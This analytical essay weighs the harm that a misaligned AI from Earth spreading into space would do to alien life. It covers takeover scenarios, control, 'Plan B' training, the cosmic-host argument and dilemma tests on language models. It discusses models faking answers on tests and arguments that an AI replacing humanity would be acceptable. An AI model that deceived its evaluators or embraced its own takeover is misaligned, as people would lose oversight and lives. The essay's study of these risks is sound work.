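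Under a theory that treats morality as a bargain for mutual advantage, we would owe the aliens nothing, because they can neither help nor threaten us. The theory has the same problem with animals and with humans born centuries from now, which many philosophers consider a reason to reject it.

Randolph and McKay appeal instead to a "cosmic Golden Rule", based on Confucius's "Never impose on others what you would not choose for yourself." They were thinking of explorers handling alien microbes, but the rule also fits an AI from Earth that might harm alien life. If engineers 100 light years away were about to switch on an AI with a 4.5% chance of consuming Earth, most humans would want them to stop.

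Häyry (2026), in *Out There No One Has a Right to Die*, raises a related objection to settling planets around other stars, which is that generations born after the pioneers set out would face dangers and harsh regimes they had never agreed to. The aliens' complaint seems stronger, because the settlers' children would at least owe their existence to the voyage, while the aliens would owe nothing to the AI.

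Distance is a more plausible excuse for not helping than for killing, because people who die from a missile have the same complaint however far away someone launched it. Delay is a little different, since economists often discount future benefits, but most philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they come later. If a death counted for 1% less with each year of delay, a death 125 years from now would count for less than a third of one today, and a death on the far side of the Galaxy, which would come much later, would count for practically nothing. Burying poison that was certain to kill people in a thousand years would also count as almost harmless.

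Uncertainty about whether any aliens live within a misaligned AI's reach lowers the expected harm but doesn't change the kind of harm. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone lives there, the expected number of deaths is a tenth of what it would be if we were certain. A demolition crew that doesn't check whether anyone is inside a building is still reckless. Randolph and McKay would require more investigation before any uncertain act that is likely to do harm. Unlike the crew, who can search the building in an afternoon, astronomers couldn't search billions of galaxies before AI developers made their decisions.

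The AI's own agency might shift some of the blame away from its developers. Parents don't become murderers when their adult son kills someone. But the developers would be more like the owner of a dangerous animal that gets out, because they would have shaped the AI's goals, however clumsily, and would have had plenty of warning that it might escape. Even if the AI deserved most of the blame, the developers would have just as much reason not to build it, because sharing the blame wouldn't reduce the harm.

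### The AI as a worthy successor

Some prominent people in AI doubt that it would be so bad for AI to replace humanity. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who imagines AIs taking over and killing everyone, then asks, "is it so bad?" He thinks it is arrogant to assume that humans should be the final form of intelligent life. The supplement also quotes a *New York Times* account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans.

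One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a utilitarian version of this view. Total utilitarians care whether beings have good lives, even if those beings don't share human goals. An AI that wanted paperclips might enjoy making them, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, so it may be common among complex minds. AIs trained on human writing might pick up many human values. Humans rarely create happy beings for their own sake, and they breed huge numbers of animals to eat. The writer concludes that aligning AI may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, though clearly good for people alive today.

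A commenter replied that total utilitarians should still want alignment, because humans who kept control could hand space over to AIs later if the AIs turned out to have good lives. The writer answered that the commenter was treating human judgment as special, which is the point in dispute.

The writer's argument also applies to aliens, though it doesn't mention them. The sunlight that falls on an Earth twin could power about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ minds at 100 watts each, roughly the power a human body uses. That is more than 30 million minds for every person on the Bronze Age planet. If those minds were conscious and happy, a strict total utilitarian would have to approve of killing the inhabitants to make room, whether the AI or humans were in charge. Many people would take this as a reason to reject total utilitarianism. Someone who believes in rights would deny that the killers' happiness could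 make up for the killing.

The AI's creations might have value even if they contained no sentient beings. *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes* (2022) suggests that if an alien ecosystem matters regardless of sentience, a sufficiently intricate artificial one might too. Galaxies filled with copies of one machine would probably not qualify. The endlessly varied puppet shows of Soares's AI might come closer, although he meant them as an example of waste.

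Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Page that a mind doesn't have to be human to matter. They care about minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and they think humanity should build a superintelligence someday. But they doubt that one built in a hurry would be conscious, or that a conscious one would want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They expect most possible minds to place no value on other kinds and to crowd them out, so they think people who want a universe with many kinds of mind should not put an intolerant one in control. They call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance". They would still let some intolerant minds exist in a diverse civilization, as long as safeguards kept them from destroying their neighbours.

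Their doubts about consciousness and their claim about what most minds would value are both guesses. The argument about tolerance would still apply to a happy AI if it destroyed every civilization it met. It won't persuade a total utilitarian, who values diversity only for the welfare it brings. But it exposes a gap in Sutton's argument, which is about humans giving way to something they made. Even if humans may give up their own place, Sutton would need a further argument to show that they may give up the place of aliens who had no part in building the AI.

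## How much the harm adds to the case for preventing misalignment

A misaligned AI that took over Earth would be a disaster for humans even if there were no aliens. How much the harm to aliens adds to the case for preventing it depends on what would have happened to them otherwise, which requires comparing three futures. In an aligned expansion, people keep control of their AI and settle other stars. In a misaligned expansion, the AI settles those stars for its own purposes. In extinction without a successor, a pandemic or a war kills everyone and leaves nothing on Earth that could spread to other stars.

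Let a good use of the space Earth could settle be worth 1, and suppose whatever the misaligned AI builds there is worth 0. Let d be the share of that space that other civilizations would have settled without us, and let w be the value of their settlement relative to a good human settlement of the same size. Let L be the value, in the same units, of the living worlds that only the misaligned AI would destroy.

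| Future | What happens to the space | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion | A good civilization from Earth fills it | 1 |
| Misaligned expansion | The AI fills it and destroys living worlds | −L |
| Extinction without a successor | Others settle a share d, and the rest stays empty | dw |

Misaligned expansion is worse than aligned expansion by 1 + L, and worse than extinction by dw + L. The displacement term, dw, appears only in the comparison with extinction, because an aligned civilization would also keep other settlers out.

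Without aliens, d and L would both be zero, and someone who thought the AI's creations worthless would have no reason to prefer extinction to a misaligned expansion. If d is 64%, as in the 2019 simulation, and we use made-up values of 0.5 for w and 0.1 for L, the first gap grows from 1 to 1.1 and the second from 0 to 0.42. If later settlers would have ruined half of the same living worlds, extinction would save only the other half, and the second gap would be 0.37.

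For anyone who measures the loss by adding up lives, L is probably far smaller than 0.1. A star like the Sun could power about 4 × 10²⁴ minds at 100 watts each. If one star in 1,000 had a Bronze Age planet with 50 million people, L would be about 10⁻²⁰. If each star would instead support a civilization of only 100 billion people, L would rise to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Including animals would make L larger, though it's unclear whether their deaths count as a loss. L is comparable to 1 only for people who think that destroying a living world is far worse than failing to create an equal number of good lives.

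### How good the other settlers would be

Riché guesses that other civilizations would produce 95 to 99% as much value per unit of resources as one from Earth. But he is comparing averages, and the average for Earth includes futures in which its AI escapes. If half of all expansions were misaligned and worthless, the average settlers would be worth at most about half as much as a good human civilization, so w would be about 0.5 even if Riché is right.

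The odds Soares gave in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* imply a much lower figure. For an alien species that had aligned its own AI, he put the odds at 1 for a future that realizes nearly all of its potential, 1 for a weaker utopia, 40 for a "pretty good" future, 45 for various kinds of "meh" and 5 for a weak dystopia. "Pretty good" means filling space with lives about as good as those of a fairly happy person in 2022. If the three good outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the others are worth nothing, w is 0.06. It drops to 0.04 if a third of the settlers are misaligned AIs. Soares therefore warns against destroying ourselves and hoping that aliens settle our part of space. He thinks the stars within about 250 million light years of Earth are at stake even if aliens exist.

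A commenter on *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* noticed that Riché's approach assumes alien civilizations would do more or less fine, and asked whether "alignment" could then still mean alignment with human values. The reply was that the argument is meant for impartial people, who would want whichever values are best if there are moral truths. If there are none, according to the reply, someone who values a thing only because humans value it should also value what aliens value. That second step is a big one, because a person can love music for what it means to humans without being committed to valuing what aliens love. For that person, w could be close to zero.

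### If humans would harm aliens too

So far the comparison assumes that humans in control of their AI would spare living worlds. But Baum and colleagues suggest that any civilization that expands as fast as it can may tend to destroy others, as humans have destroyed many species on Earth. They add that aliens who valued civilizations for their own sake might want ours to change its behavior.

Let h be the fraction of the loss L that an aligned civilization would also cause. The gap between aligned and misaligned expansion shrinks to

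1 + (1 − h)L

and if h is 1, the aliens add nothing to the reasons for preferring alignment. The gap between misaligned expansion and extinction stays the same, but aligned expansion is now better than extinction by only

1 − hL − dw

which can be negative. With d at 64%, w and L both at 1 and h at 40%, aligned expansion is worth 0.6 and extinction 0.64. Someone with those values would have to think it better for the universe if humans died out before they could leave. Few people would set L that high, but the example shows that concern for aliens doesn't automatically favour a human future.

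A commenter on *questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* says that surviving humans might enslave aliens, wipe out a civilization that would have achieved more than ours, or build something that kills every civilization it meets. The commenter cites European colonialism as a precedent for the first two. Preventing pandemics and nuclear wars makes it more likely that people will be around to build something that destructive, while work on AI risk makes it less likely that they will build it.

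### Preventing a pandemic or preventing a misaligned expansion

Suppose a funder can lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, or the chance of a misaligned expansion by one point, and that a good human future takes the place of whichever disaster it prevents. The first gains 1 − dw and the second 1 + L, so the ratio of their values is

(1 + L) / (1 − dw)

If w is 1 and L is 0, this simplifies to 1 / (1 − d).

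| Share others would settle (d) | Their relative value (w) | Value of preventing misaligned expansion, relative to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 1 |
| 64% | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 64% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 64% | 1 | 2.8 |
| 84% | 1 | 6.3 |
| 64% | −1 | 0.6 |

The ratio is about 3 with the simulation's figure and about 6 with Riché's 84%. It rises because preventing extinction becomes less valuable, while preventing a misaligned expansion is still worth 1. If, as in the last row, aliens would do as much harm as humans would do good, preventing extinction is the better choice because it also keeps the aliens out.

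The ratio would stay the same if rivals claimed most of the reachable universe first. If Earth's probes could claim only 5% of it, for example, both kinds of prevention would be worth a twentieth as much.

Tabarrok argued that if aliens would fill the space we left, the universe would lose little if we failed, so people should be more willing to gamble on technologies that could bring either utopia or ruin, such as AI and biotechnology. Suppose a successful gamble would double the value of the future from 1 to 2. With d at 84% and w at 1, a failure that ended in extinction would reduce that value by only 0.16, so the gamble would be worth taking if the chance of success were above 14%. A failure that released a misaligned AI would lose the full 1, so the chance of success would have to be above 50%. His conclusion may therefore hold for biotechnology, but it does not hold for an AI that would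 spread.

### Riché's four interventions

Those ratios assume that people who survive a pandemic go on to build a good future. They might build a misaligned AI instead, and Riché's model allows for this. Let e be the probability that anything from Earth spreads into space, a the probability that it is aligned if it does, and c the value that other civilizations would produce in the same space if nothing from Earth took it. The expected value of the future is then

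e × a + (1 − e) × c

because an aligned civilization is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. Riché sets c at 75% of a. The 75% comes from multiplying 84%, the share that others would settle, by 90%, a slightly cautious guess at how well they would use it.

He assumes that an aligned AI always spreads and a misaligned one spreads half the time. In his optimistic scenario, alignment succeeds 50% of the time. An AI from Earth then spreads 75% of the time, and it is aligned in two thirds of those cases, so c is 0.5. In his pessimistic scenario, alignment succeeds 1% of the time.

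Each intervention receives the same effort. Riché assumes that effort moves a probability p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), so a 50% chance is much easier to shift than a 1% or 99% chance. The fourth row covers making humanity's future both more likely to exist and more likely to be aligned, which is what Riché says most AI safety work now aims to do.

| Intervention | Optimistic, aliens ignored | Optimistic, aliens included | Pessimistic, aliens ignored | Pessimistic, aliens included |
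|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent pandemics and nuclear war | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Stop misaligned AIs from spreading | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Make whatever spreads more likely to be aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Split effort between survival and alignment | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

In the model, including aliens cuts the value of preventing pandemics and nuclear war by three quarters. Stopping a misaligned AI from spreading has no value if the universe is otherwise empty. With aliens included, it is a little over half as valuable as alignment work in the optimistic scenario and about a fifth as valuable in the pessimistic one. The value of alignment work doesn't change, because the model has no term for the living worlds the AI would destroy.

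Adding such a term would raise both values. With L at 0.5 in the optimistic scenario, alignment would be worth 0.33 and stopping the spread would be worth 0.25. As L grows, it matters less whether a good civilization or nothing replaces the misaligned AI, because most of the benefit comes from the worlds that survive.

The weakest assumption is probably that aliens fail at alignment exactly as often as humans do, and nobody has data on how often aliens fail. In the pessimistic scenario, this assumption makes nearly all alien settlers worthless too, so there is little point in saving space for them. If humans instead succeed 1% of the time but two thirds of alien settlers are aligned, stopping the spread would be worth 0.12, more than six times as much as alignment work. Preventing pandemics would be worth −0.12, because the survivors would usually build an AI that shut out better settlers.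 *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* includes one author's similar view that saving humanity is probably good, but that extinction would be preferable if humans were more likely than the average species to build a misaligned AI.

The 90% is also very uncertain. Riché thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 25% and 200%. At 25%, stopping the spread is worth only 0.03 in the optimistic scenario and preventing pandemics is worth 0.10. At 200%, stopping the spread is worth 0.28, which is more than alignment, and preventing pandemics is harmful.

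His rule about effort matters most when the odds are poor. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment work is worth about five times as much as stopping the spread if the rule is applied, and 67 times as much if it isn't. The rule is a guess about how hard each probability is to change, and it doesn't account for how many people already work on each problem or whether they have any promising ideas.

### How the loss depends on how common life is

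A toy model can only illustrate what happens as other civilizations become more common, because it leaves out when each civilization starts. Olson includes these start times when he calculates how much space each civilization ends up with.

Suppose that x other spacefaring civilizations begin in the reachable universe and that they and Earth's AI all get equal shares. The AI then gets 1/(1 + x) of the space. Suppose also that others would have settled a fraction x/(1 + x) of the AI's share in its absence. That fraction is zero if there are no others, a half if there is one, and close to 100% if there are many. The AI therefore displaces others from

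x / (1 + x)²

of the reachable universe. This has a maximum of 25% when x is 1. With fewer civilizations there is hardly anyone to displace, and with more of them the AI doesn't get much space to begin with.

If B living worlds are spread evenly through the same region, and the AI destroys all it reaches, it destroys B/(1 + x) of them. Other civilizations might have destroyed many of these anyway. If those civilizations are all as destructive as the AI, B/(1 + x)² worlds are lost only because of the AI.

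| Other spacefaring civilizations (x) | AI's share of space | Space taken from others | Worlds destroyed if B is 1,000 | Of these, lost only because of the AI | Worlds destroyed if B is 10¹⁸ | Of these, lost only because of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 980 | 9.9 × 10¹⁷ | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 500 | 250 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 48 | 2 | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |

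An x of 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance that at least one other spacefaring civilization exists. The larger B corresponds to about one world with life for every 5,000 stars that probes could reach at 80% of light speed.

With 20 others, the AI's share in the toy model is close to the 5% average in the 2019 simulation. But without the AI, others would settle 95% of that share in the toy model and 64% in the simulation. The simulation's figure is lower because its average includes nearly empty universes.

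The figures for worlds lost only because of the AI may be too low when there are many civilizations, since some of them might look after living worlds. If civilizations that did so held half of the other civilizations' space, the last figure in the table would rise from 2.3 × 10¹⁵ to 2.5 × 10¹⁶. But Olson points out that even a peaceful species could release a destructive AI by accident, which is a reason not to expect many civilizations to look after living worlds.

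x and B are connected, because spacefaring civilizations come from living worlds. If a fraction f of living worlds produce one, then x is f × B, and the number of worlds the AI destroys can never exceed 1/f, however common life is. If one living world in 1,000 produced a spacefaring civilization, the AI could destroy at most about 1,000 worlds before it ran into other spacefaring civilizations. If only one in 10²⁰ did, B could be 10¹⁸ and the AI could still destroy nearly all of those worlds. The worst case is therefore that life is common but very rarely becomes spacefaring.

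Even a small chance of that case largely determines the expected loss. Someone who gave it a 1% probability, and otherwise expected 1,000 living worlds and 20 rivals, would expect the AI to cause the loss of about 10¹⁶ worlds, nearly all of them because of that 1% chance.

### "Trillions of times worse"

The 2025 essay *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* gives the most extreme estimate of the harm. It claims that if life is common but superintelligence is rare, letting a misaligned AI loose could be a moral catastrophe "trillions of times worse than anything humans have previously done".

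Suppose there are 10¹⁸ living worlds with histories like Earth's and almost no other spacefaring civilizations. At any moment about one living world in 400,000 would have farmers, so the AI would find around 2.5 trillion farming societies. If each had 50 million people, the AI would kill about 1.2 × 10²⁰ people, or 1.8 trillion times as many as the Second World War, which killed about 70 million.

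So the arithmetic can produce the claimed figure, but its assumptions have a problem. For space to be that empty, fewer than one in 250 trillion of those farming societies could have spread or released an AI that spread. If Earth were typical of them, its chance of releasing such an AI would be just as small. Multiplying that chance by the death toll gives an expected loss of about half a million people, which is terrible but less than a hundredth of the number killed in the war.

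If the chance is instead 5%, as in the earlier made-up example, farming societies must be scarce. With one other spacefaring civilization in the reachable universe, about 20 societies would ever get as far as we have. If the AI reached all 20 while they were still farming, a billion people would die, 14 times as many as in the war.

The larger figure might still be right if most alien societies never develop the technology to build an AI. A species that lived underwater might have language and mourn its dead for millions of years without ever making fire, let alone computers. There could then be trillions of societies that never build an AI, and Earth's high chance of building one would not be evidence of theirs.

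The other way is to count animals. On the same assumptions, about 15% of the living worlds would have animals but no farmers. If each had a trillion fish, very roughly what humans catch in a year, the AI would kill about 1,500 trillion times as many as humans would catch in a century. Animals don't build AIs, so this version avoids the contradiction. A commenter on the essay objected that aliens can't be common because otherwise the galaxies would already be full, but that objection too applies only to aliens who travel.

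The claim is therefore strongest for the victims whose deaths are hardest to evaluate. The essay says "any utilitarian perspective" implies a clear duty to reduce the risk, yet a utilitarian who thinks most wild animals' lives are miserable might see their extinction as a relief. Microbes would outnumber everything else, but according to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), most people who write about the ethics of alien life grant moral status only to sentient beings. The minority who grant it to living worlds of every kind have nothing to compare the loss with, since humans have never destroyed a living world.

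### Whose decisions it would change

An extra harm changes a decision only if the decision was close. Suppose a government thinks that a new AI would bring 100 units of benefit and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would do 900 units of harm to humans. The expected harm is 90, so the government goes ahead. If harm to aliens made the disaster a fifth worse, the expected harm would be 108 and the government should stop. If it had already estimated the harm to humans at 5,000, it would have stopped without considering aliens.

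Longtermists, who consider improving the far future a key moral priority, are mostly in the second position. They already count the loss of everything humanity might have done in space, and L is tiny by comparison for anyone who adds up lives. For them, the harm to aliens mainly affects how to divide money between AI and other dangers. By Riché's count, the grant maker Open Philanthropy spent 18.4% of its 2024 grants on risks from advanced AI and 4% on biosecurity and pandemics. If preventing extinction is worth a sixth as much as preventing a misaligned expansion, that is a reason to move some of the 4% to AI, unless pandemics are much easier to prevent.

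This isn't much of a reason to move money out of longtermist work altogether. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay pointed out that what humanity could do in the solar system alone would far exceed everything it does on Earth today. Another replied that the comparison should be with other ways of improving the far future, where even a factor of ten could change the ranking.

Harm to aliens gives people more reason to change their minds if they care more about harming others than about good that never comes to exist. On Earth, someone who gave no weight to unborn generations would count only the 8 billion people an AI might kill. The billion farmers on 20 planets would add an eighth to that, and if trillions of societies that never built computers were also harmed, the human deaths would be a negligible share of the total. Such a person might also accept the risk AI poses to humans, because humans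 could gain from it, but reject the risk to aliens, who could not.

A concern with suffering in particular has less predictable effects. In *questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, another author maintains that no amount of happiness could make up for some kinds of suffering, such as a week of the worst possible torture. The author would refuse that week whatever the reward, suspects that many other people would too, and knows of no argument strong enough to override the refusal. The best-known counterargument is that people accept small risks of early death for modest benefits. The author replies that dying early means losing something good, which is different from being tortured.

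If that is right, a wonderful human future couldn't compensate for a planet of people who starved in the dark. But if there would have been even more suffering on the planet without the AI, someone who holds this view might prefer that the AI arrive. The view supports preventing misalignment most clearly if the AI would keep captives or run painful simulations.

The harm to aliens shouldn't add to the case for anyone who gives no weight to beings outside Earth or to events more than a century away. It may also add nothing for people who distrust calculations in which a tiny probability multiplies an enormous stake. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) discusses this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, in relation to speculative risks from physics. The name comes from a story in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginable number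 of people if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can name a number large enough to make handing over the money seem worthwhile. People who always accepted such reasoning would end up basing their decisions on many far-fetched dangers.

Counting harm to aliens can make the case for preventing misalignment seem almost unaffected by doubts about the risk. Thorstad argues that doubts about power-seeking AI make it relatively more attractive to work on poverty, global health or climate change. If those doubts cut the chance of a takeover from 10% to one in 10,000, the expected loss would fall by a factor of 1,000. But someone who multiplied by 10¹⁸ living worlds would still get an enormous expected loss. They would reach the same conclusion whether or not the critics were right, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the method.

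However, the chance of the harm may not be tiny, even if one person's chance of preventing it is. If there is a 5% chance that an AI from Earth takes over and spreads, and a 50% chance that it would then find life somewhere, the chance that it reaches a living world is 2.5%, which is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. The chance that one donor or one engineer makes the difference is much smaller, perhaps one in a million. People who ignore chances that small have no reason to act on the aliens' behalf, but by the same rule they would have no reason to vote in a US presidential election, where a single vote is even less likely to decide the result.

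## Proposals to limit the harm if alignment fails

People can't protect aliens from a misaligned AI once it has taken control of Earth, so any safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Researchers have suggested shaping the AI's preferences, teaching it to respect the norms of powerful strangers, and warning the aliens.

### Keeping a misaligned AI at home

Riché calls work on what happens after alignment fails "Plan B". One aim is to make a misaligned AI less likely to spread into space, which in his optimistic scenario is worth a little over half as much as alignment work. He suggests that developers always train towards the values they would want a misaligned AI to have. If alignment succeeds, the AI will let people correct it and give it better values later, and if alignment fails, it might at least have little interest in spreading into space.

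The difficulty is that developers would also have trained this AI not to seize power, and that training would have failed. Plan B can work only if a dislike of expansion is easier to instil than obedience. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, gives some reason to think that some traits are easier to instil than others. Willingness to accept correction may be unnatural and rarely produced by training, but other traits, such as an absence of spite, might be much more common. A dislike of expansion is probably one of the harder traits to instil, since most large goals would give the AI a reason to overcome it.

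Developers could fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to turn down offers of extra resources. But they can't easily show it what controlling a planet would be like, and Finnveden worries that fine-tuning would work only in the cases developers can test. He has more confidence in traits that appear after larger changes, such as changes to a model's design or its main training data. As a last resort, developers could train several models in different ways and release the one that tests best, though the models might realize what the tests were for and fake their answers. If one model in five wanted to expand and half of those hid it, a model that passed would still have an 11% chance of wanting to expand, compared with 20% before the test.

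Giving an AI a modest goal would not be enough to protect alien life, because the AI could still use other stars to keep checking that it had met the goal, like the paperclip maker in Nick Bostrom's example. Developers would have to give the AI an aversion to sending out self-copying machines. That aversion would have to persist even if the AI feared rivals, and any successors the AI built would have to share it.

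Plan B can also conflict with protecting people. AI control means monitoring and restricting AIs that might be misaligned, so that they can't do serious harm. Riché points out that it works best on weak AIs, which are also the ones most likely to kill everyone and then break down before leaving Earth. If people survived a weak AI but later lost control of a stronger one, aliens would be worse off. He doubts that this makes control harmful overall. It could do so only if the people saved by control were likely to fail at alignment later.

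### Making it a better neighbour

Finnveden also lists traits that would make a misaligned AI easier for others to coexist with. It should have no spite, meaning no desire to frustrate others as an end in itself. It should also value extra resources less the more it has, and be ready to cooperate with agents who reason as it does. Human sadism shows that spite can arise without anyone intending it, and Finnveden thinks training only on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, might encourage it. Developers could test this by comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models also trained on games in which both sides can win.

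Another proposal aims to limit the harm from blackmail. Anyone able to destroy living planets could blackmail an AI that cared about them. The AI could adopt a surrogate goal, such as caring just as much about a certain worthless asteroid. A blackmailer could then threaten the asteroid instead, and nobody would die if the bargaining failed. This works only if the AI really adopts the new goal and others believe that it has.

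These traits would mostly help civilizations about as powerful as the AI. An AI without spite would not want to torture the people of a Bronze Age planet, but it might still take their sunlight. Its readiness to compromise wouldn't help them, because they would have nothing to offer. They would need an AI with some concern for weak beings. Finnveden discusses giving an AI such concern for humans, and suggests that treating AI systems well might encourage it by appealing to a sense of justice. To protect such aliens, developers would have to make sure the concern extended to creatures who had never done anything for the AI.

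Finnveden also argues that people should care how their AI treats strangers because of evidential cooperation in large worlds, an argument Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017. If the universe is large enough, it contains many civilizations that we will never meet, and some of them reason much as we do. Under evidential decision theory, our choice is evidence about theirs. Suppose we value music and a distant civilization values mathematics, and each of us can make our AI more considerate towards strangers by giving up a little of what we want. If we do, we should expect more such civilizations to do the same, and some of their AIs will meet civilizations that love music. We therefore have a reason to help strangers even if we don't share their values.

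Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, estimates how much difference this makes. Let f be the average overlap between our values and another civilization's. Let r be how strongly our choices are linked to those of civilizations that don't share our values, compared with those that do. Helping a random civilization then becomes more important, relative to promoting our own values, by a factor of

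1 + r × (1 − f) / f

Finnveden's guesses of 18% for f and a third for r give a factor of about 2.5. He calls the numbers terrible and expects that with more thought he would settle on a factor between 1.5 and 10. With the same r, the factor is 34 if f is 1% and only 1.04 if f is 90%, so the argument matters most to people who would otherwise care little about aliens. The argument also depends heavily on r. If our choices are linked only to those of agents who share our values, r is zero and the argument adds nothing. One reader objected that a source Finnveden cites on this point concerns agents who aren't exact copies of us but might still share our values.

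A misaligned AI might also accept this reasoning and treat others better because of it. But Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* notes that such an AI would spare humans only if some distant agents specifically wanted civilizations like ours to survive. The same condition must apply to a planet of animals. Finnveden also warns that agents who think about distant civilizations too early might rush into unwise commitments, and suggests that it might be better to keep early AIs from thinking about such civilizations.

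*distant SIs*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, recommends designing the first superintelligence so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. One reason is that an AI might model an alien civilization in such detail that the simulated aliens could suffer. Developers can't follow this advice and also teach the same AI to cooperate with distant civilizations. They could still train it not to be spiteful, since that training needn't mention aliens.

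### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) wants AI to do more than avoid spite. The "cosmic host" is his term for the beings, whatever they are, whose preferences and agreements dominate the universe at the largest scale. They might be old civilizations, their AIs, the operators of a simulation or a god. He thinks a host probably exists because one could exist in any of several separate ways. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations.

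Bostrom argues that if the host has norms, we should build an AI that respects them, partly because the host might reward or punish us for how our AI behaves. We also have moral reasons to be humble. Our species is young and has a troubled history, so we shouldn't assume that our own values must prevail everywhere.

Bostrom expects the host to care a lot about whether a new AI is cooperative and can be satisfied with limited resources. Human values seem to be like this, because most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. He suggests that giving an AI such a goal could be easier than aligning it fully, so the idea might also be useful for Plan B.

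The host might not want alignment, however. Bostrom thinks it would want us to succeed if failed attempts tend to produce AIs with competing, resource-hungry goals. But if failures everywhere produce the same goal, and most of the host consists of AIs with that goal, it might prefer that we fail too. Respecting that host's wishes would not make an AI any safer for living worlds.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 post, identifies five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument, each depending on the ones before it. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some useful sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the universe at large. Those preferences must give us a reason to comply, and an AI must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%.

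The post proposes norms that a host might share, including moral weight for every being that can be wronged, priority for preventing extreme suffering, and caution about irreversible destruction. These norms would protect a planet with a Bronze Age civilization. But the post derives them for agents who are already reflective and cooperative, and a host made up of conquerors might agree only to leave one another alone.

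### Tests on language models

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a follow-up by the same author, tested whether language models would adopt this outlook. Six simulated delegates with different ethical views, one representing the cosmic host, amended a 37-clause statement of values modelled on an early one from the AI company Anthropic. A model then combined their amendments into two documents, one expressing 10% confidence in a host and the other 90%. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, instead describes such percentages as the host delegate's share of the vote.

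Each model read one of these documents, or none, and then faced 30 dilemmas that language models had written based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each dilemma, it chose between human welfare, reducing suffering, and what the host would presumably want. Google's Gemini 3 Pro picked the host's option 18% of the time without a document and 35% with the 90% version. With the 10% version, its share fell by 15 points. With the 90% version, the share rose by 12 points for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by three for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked the host's option less often than it had without a document.

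Most models went through the dilemmas three times, giving 90 answers each, so a change of three points is about three answers. The author also tested a document that left out aliens and simulations and kept only the advice to choose as if setting a policy for all similar agents. Gemini 3 Pro's share rose by 25 points with this document, which suggests that the model wasn't just reacting to talk of aliens. But the document also lacked the 90% version's rule that preventing severe suffering comes first, and the author acknowledges that this could explain part of the rise.

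A high score in these tests doesn't necessarily mean that a model would treat other beings well. In one dilemma, the host's option was to keep an engine running while trillions of simulated beings suffered. Several models chose it without a document but switched to reducing suffering after reading the 90% version, because of the rule about severe suffering. The tests also changed only what the models read beforehand, which is a much weaker intervention than training. A model's answers to stories after reading a document are poor evidence of what it would do after taking over a planet.

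### Warning the aliens

In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, James Miller and Turchin propose warning aliens so that they can protect themselves. They think an AI from Earth would spread fastest by radio. In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Turchin describes a signal that contains instructions for building a self-replicating AI. Aliens who followed the instructions would lose their planet even if no probe reached it.

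The proposed warning would tell listeners not to run or build anything sent from Earth until they had confirmed that no hostile AI controlled the planet. If they followed it, the AI would have to send probes, which are slower than radio, so distant civilizations would have time to prepare.

Miller and Turchin also hope to influence the AI. The message would ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and the AI might learn of this request from its training data. They add that slower expansion would make a takeover less attractive. This effect is probably tiny, since the AI would lose little by expanding later.

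One commenter on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* objected that few aliens would hear the warning at the right time. Humans will probably spend only a couple of centuries between inventing radio and either destroying themselves or growing wiser. If civilizations arose at random times over a billion years and each spent 200 years in that stage, a message would reach only about one in five million of them while they were in it. The reply was that the benefit could be enormous and sending the message would cost very little. That may justify a cheap broadcast, but the same kind of reasoning leads to Pascal's mugging.

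The signal might also be too weak. Suppose a dish 300 metres wide could just detect it at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. Signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a civilization in Andromeda would need a dish about 180,000 kilometres wide, or 14 times the width of Earth. Supporters answered that advanced civilizations would have bigger receivers. Another commenter replied that such advanced aliens would probably already have their own AI and wouldn't need the warning. Supporters suggested asking them for help instead, though help from Andromeda would take at least five million years to arrive.

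Listeners would also have to understand the message. Miller and Turchin mention CosmicOS, an artificial language meant for any civilization that knows physics and computing. A commenter asked whether physicists who had never seen it could decipher it, and nobody in the discussion knew of a test. One suggestion was to begin with simple pictures, coded like an old television signal.

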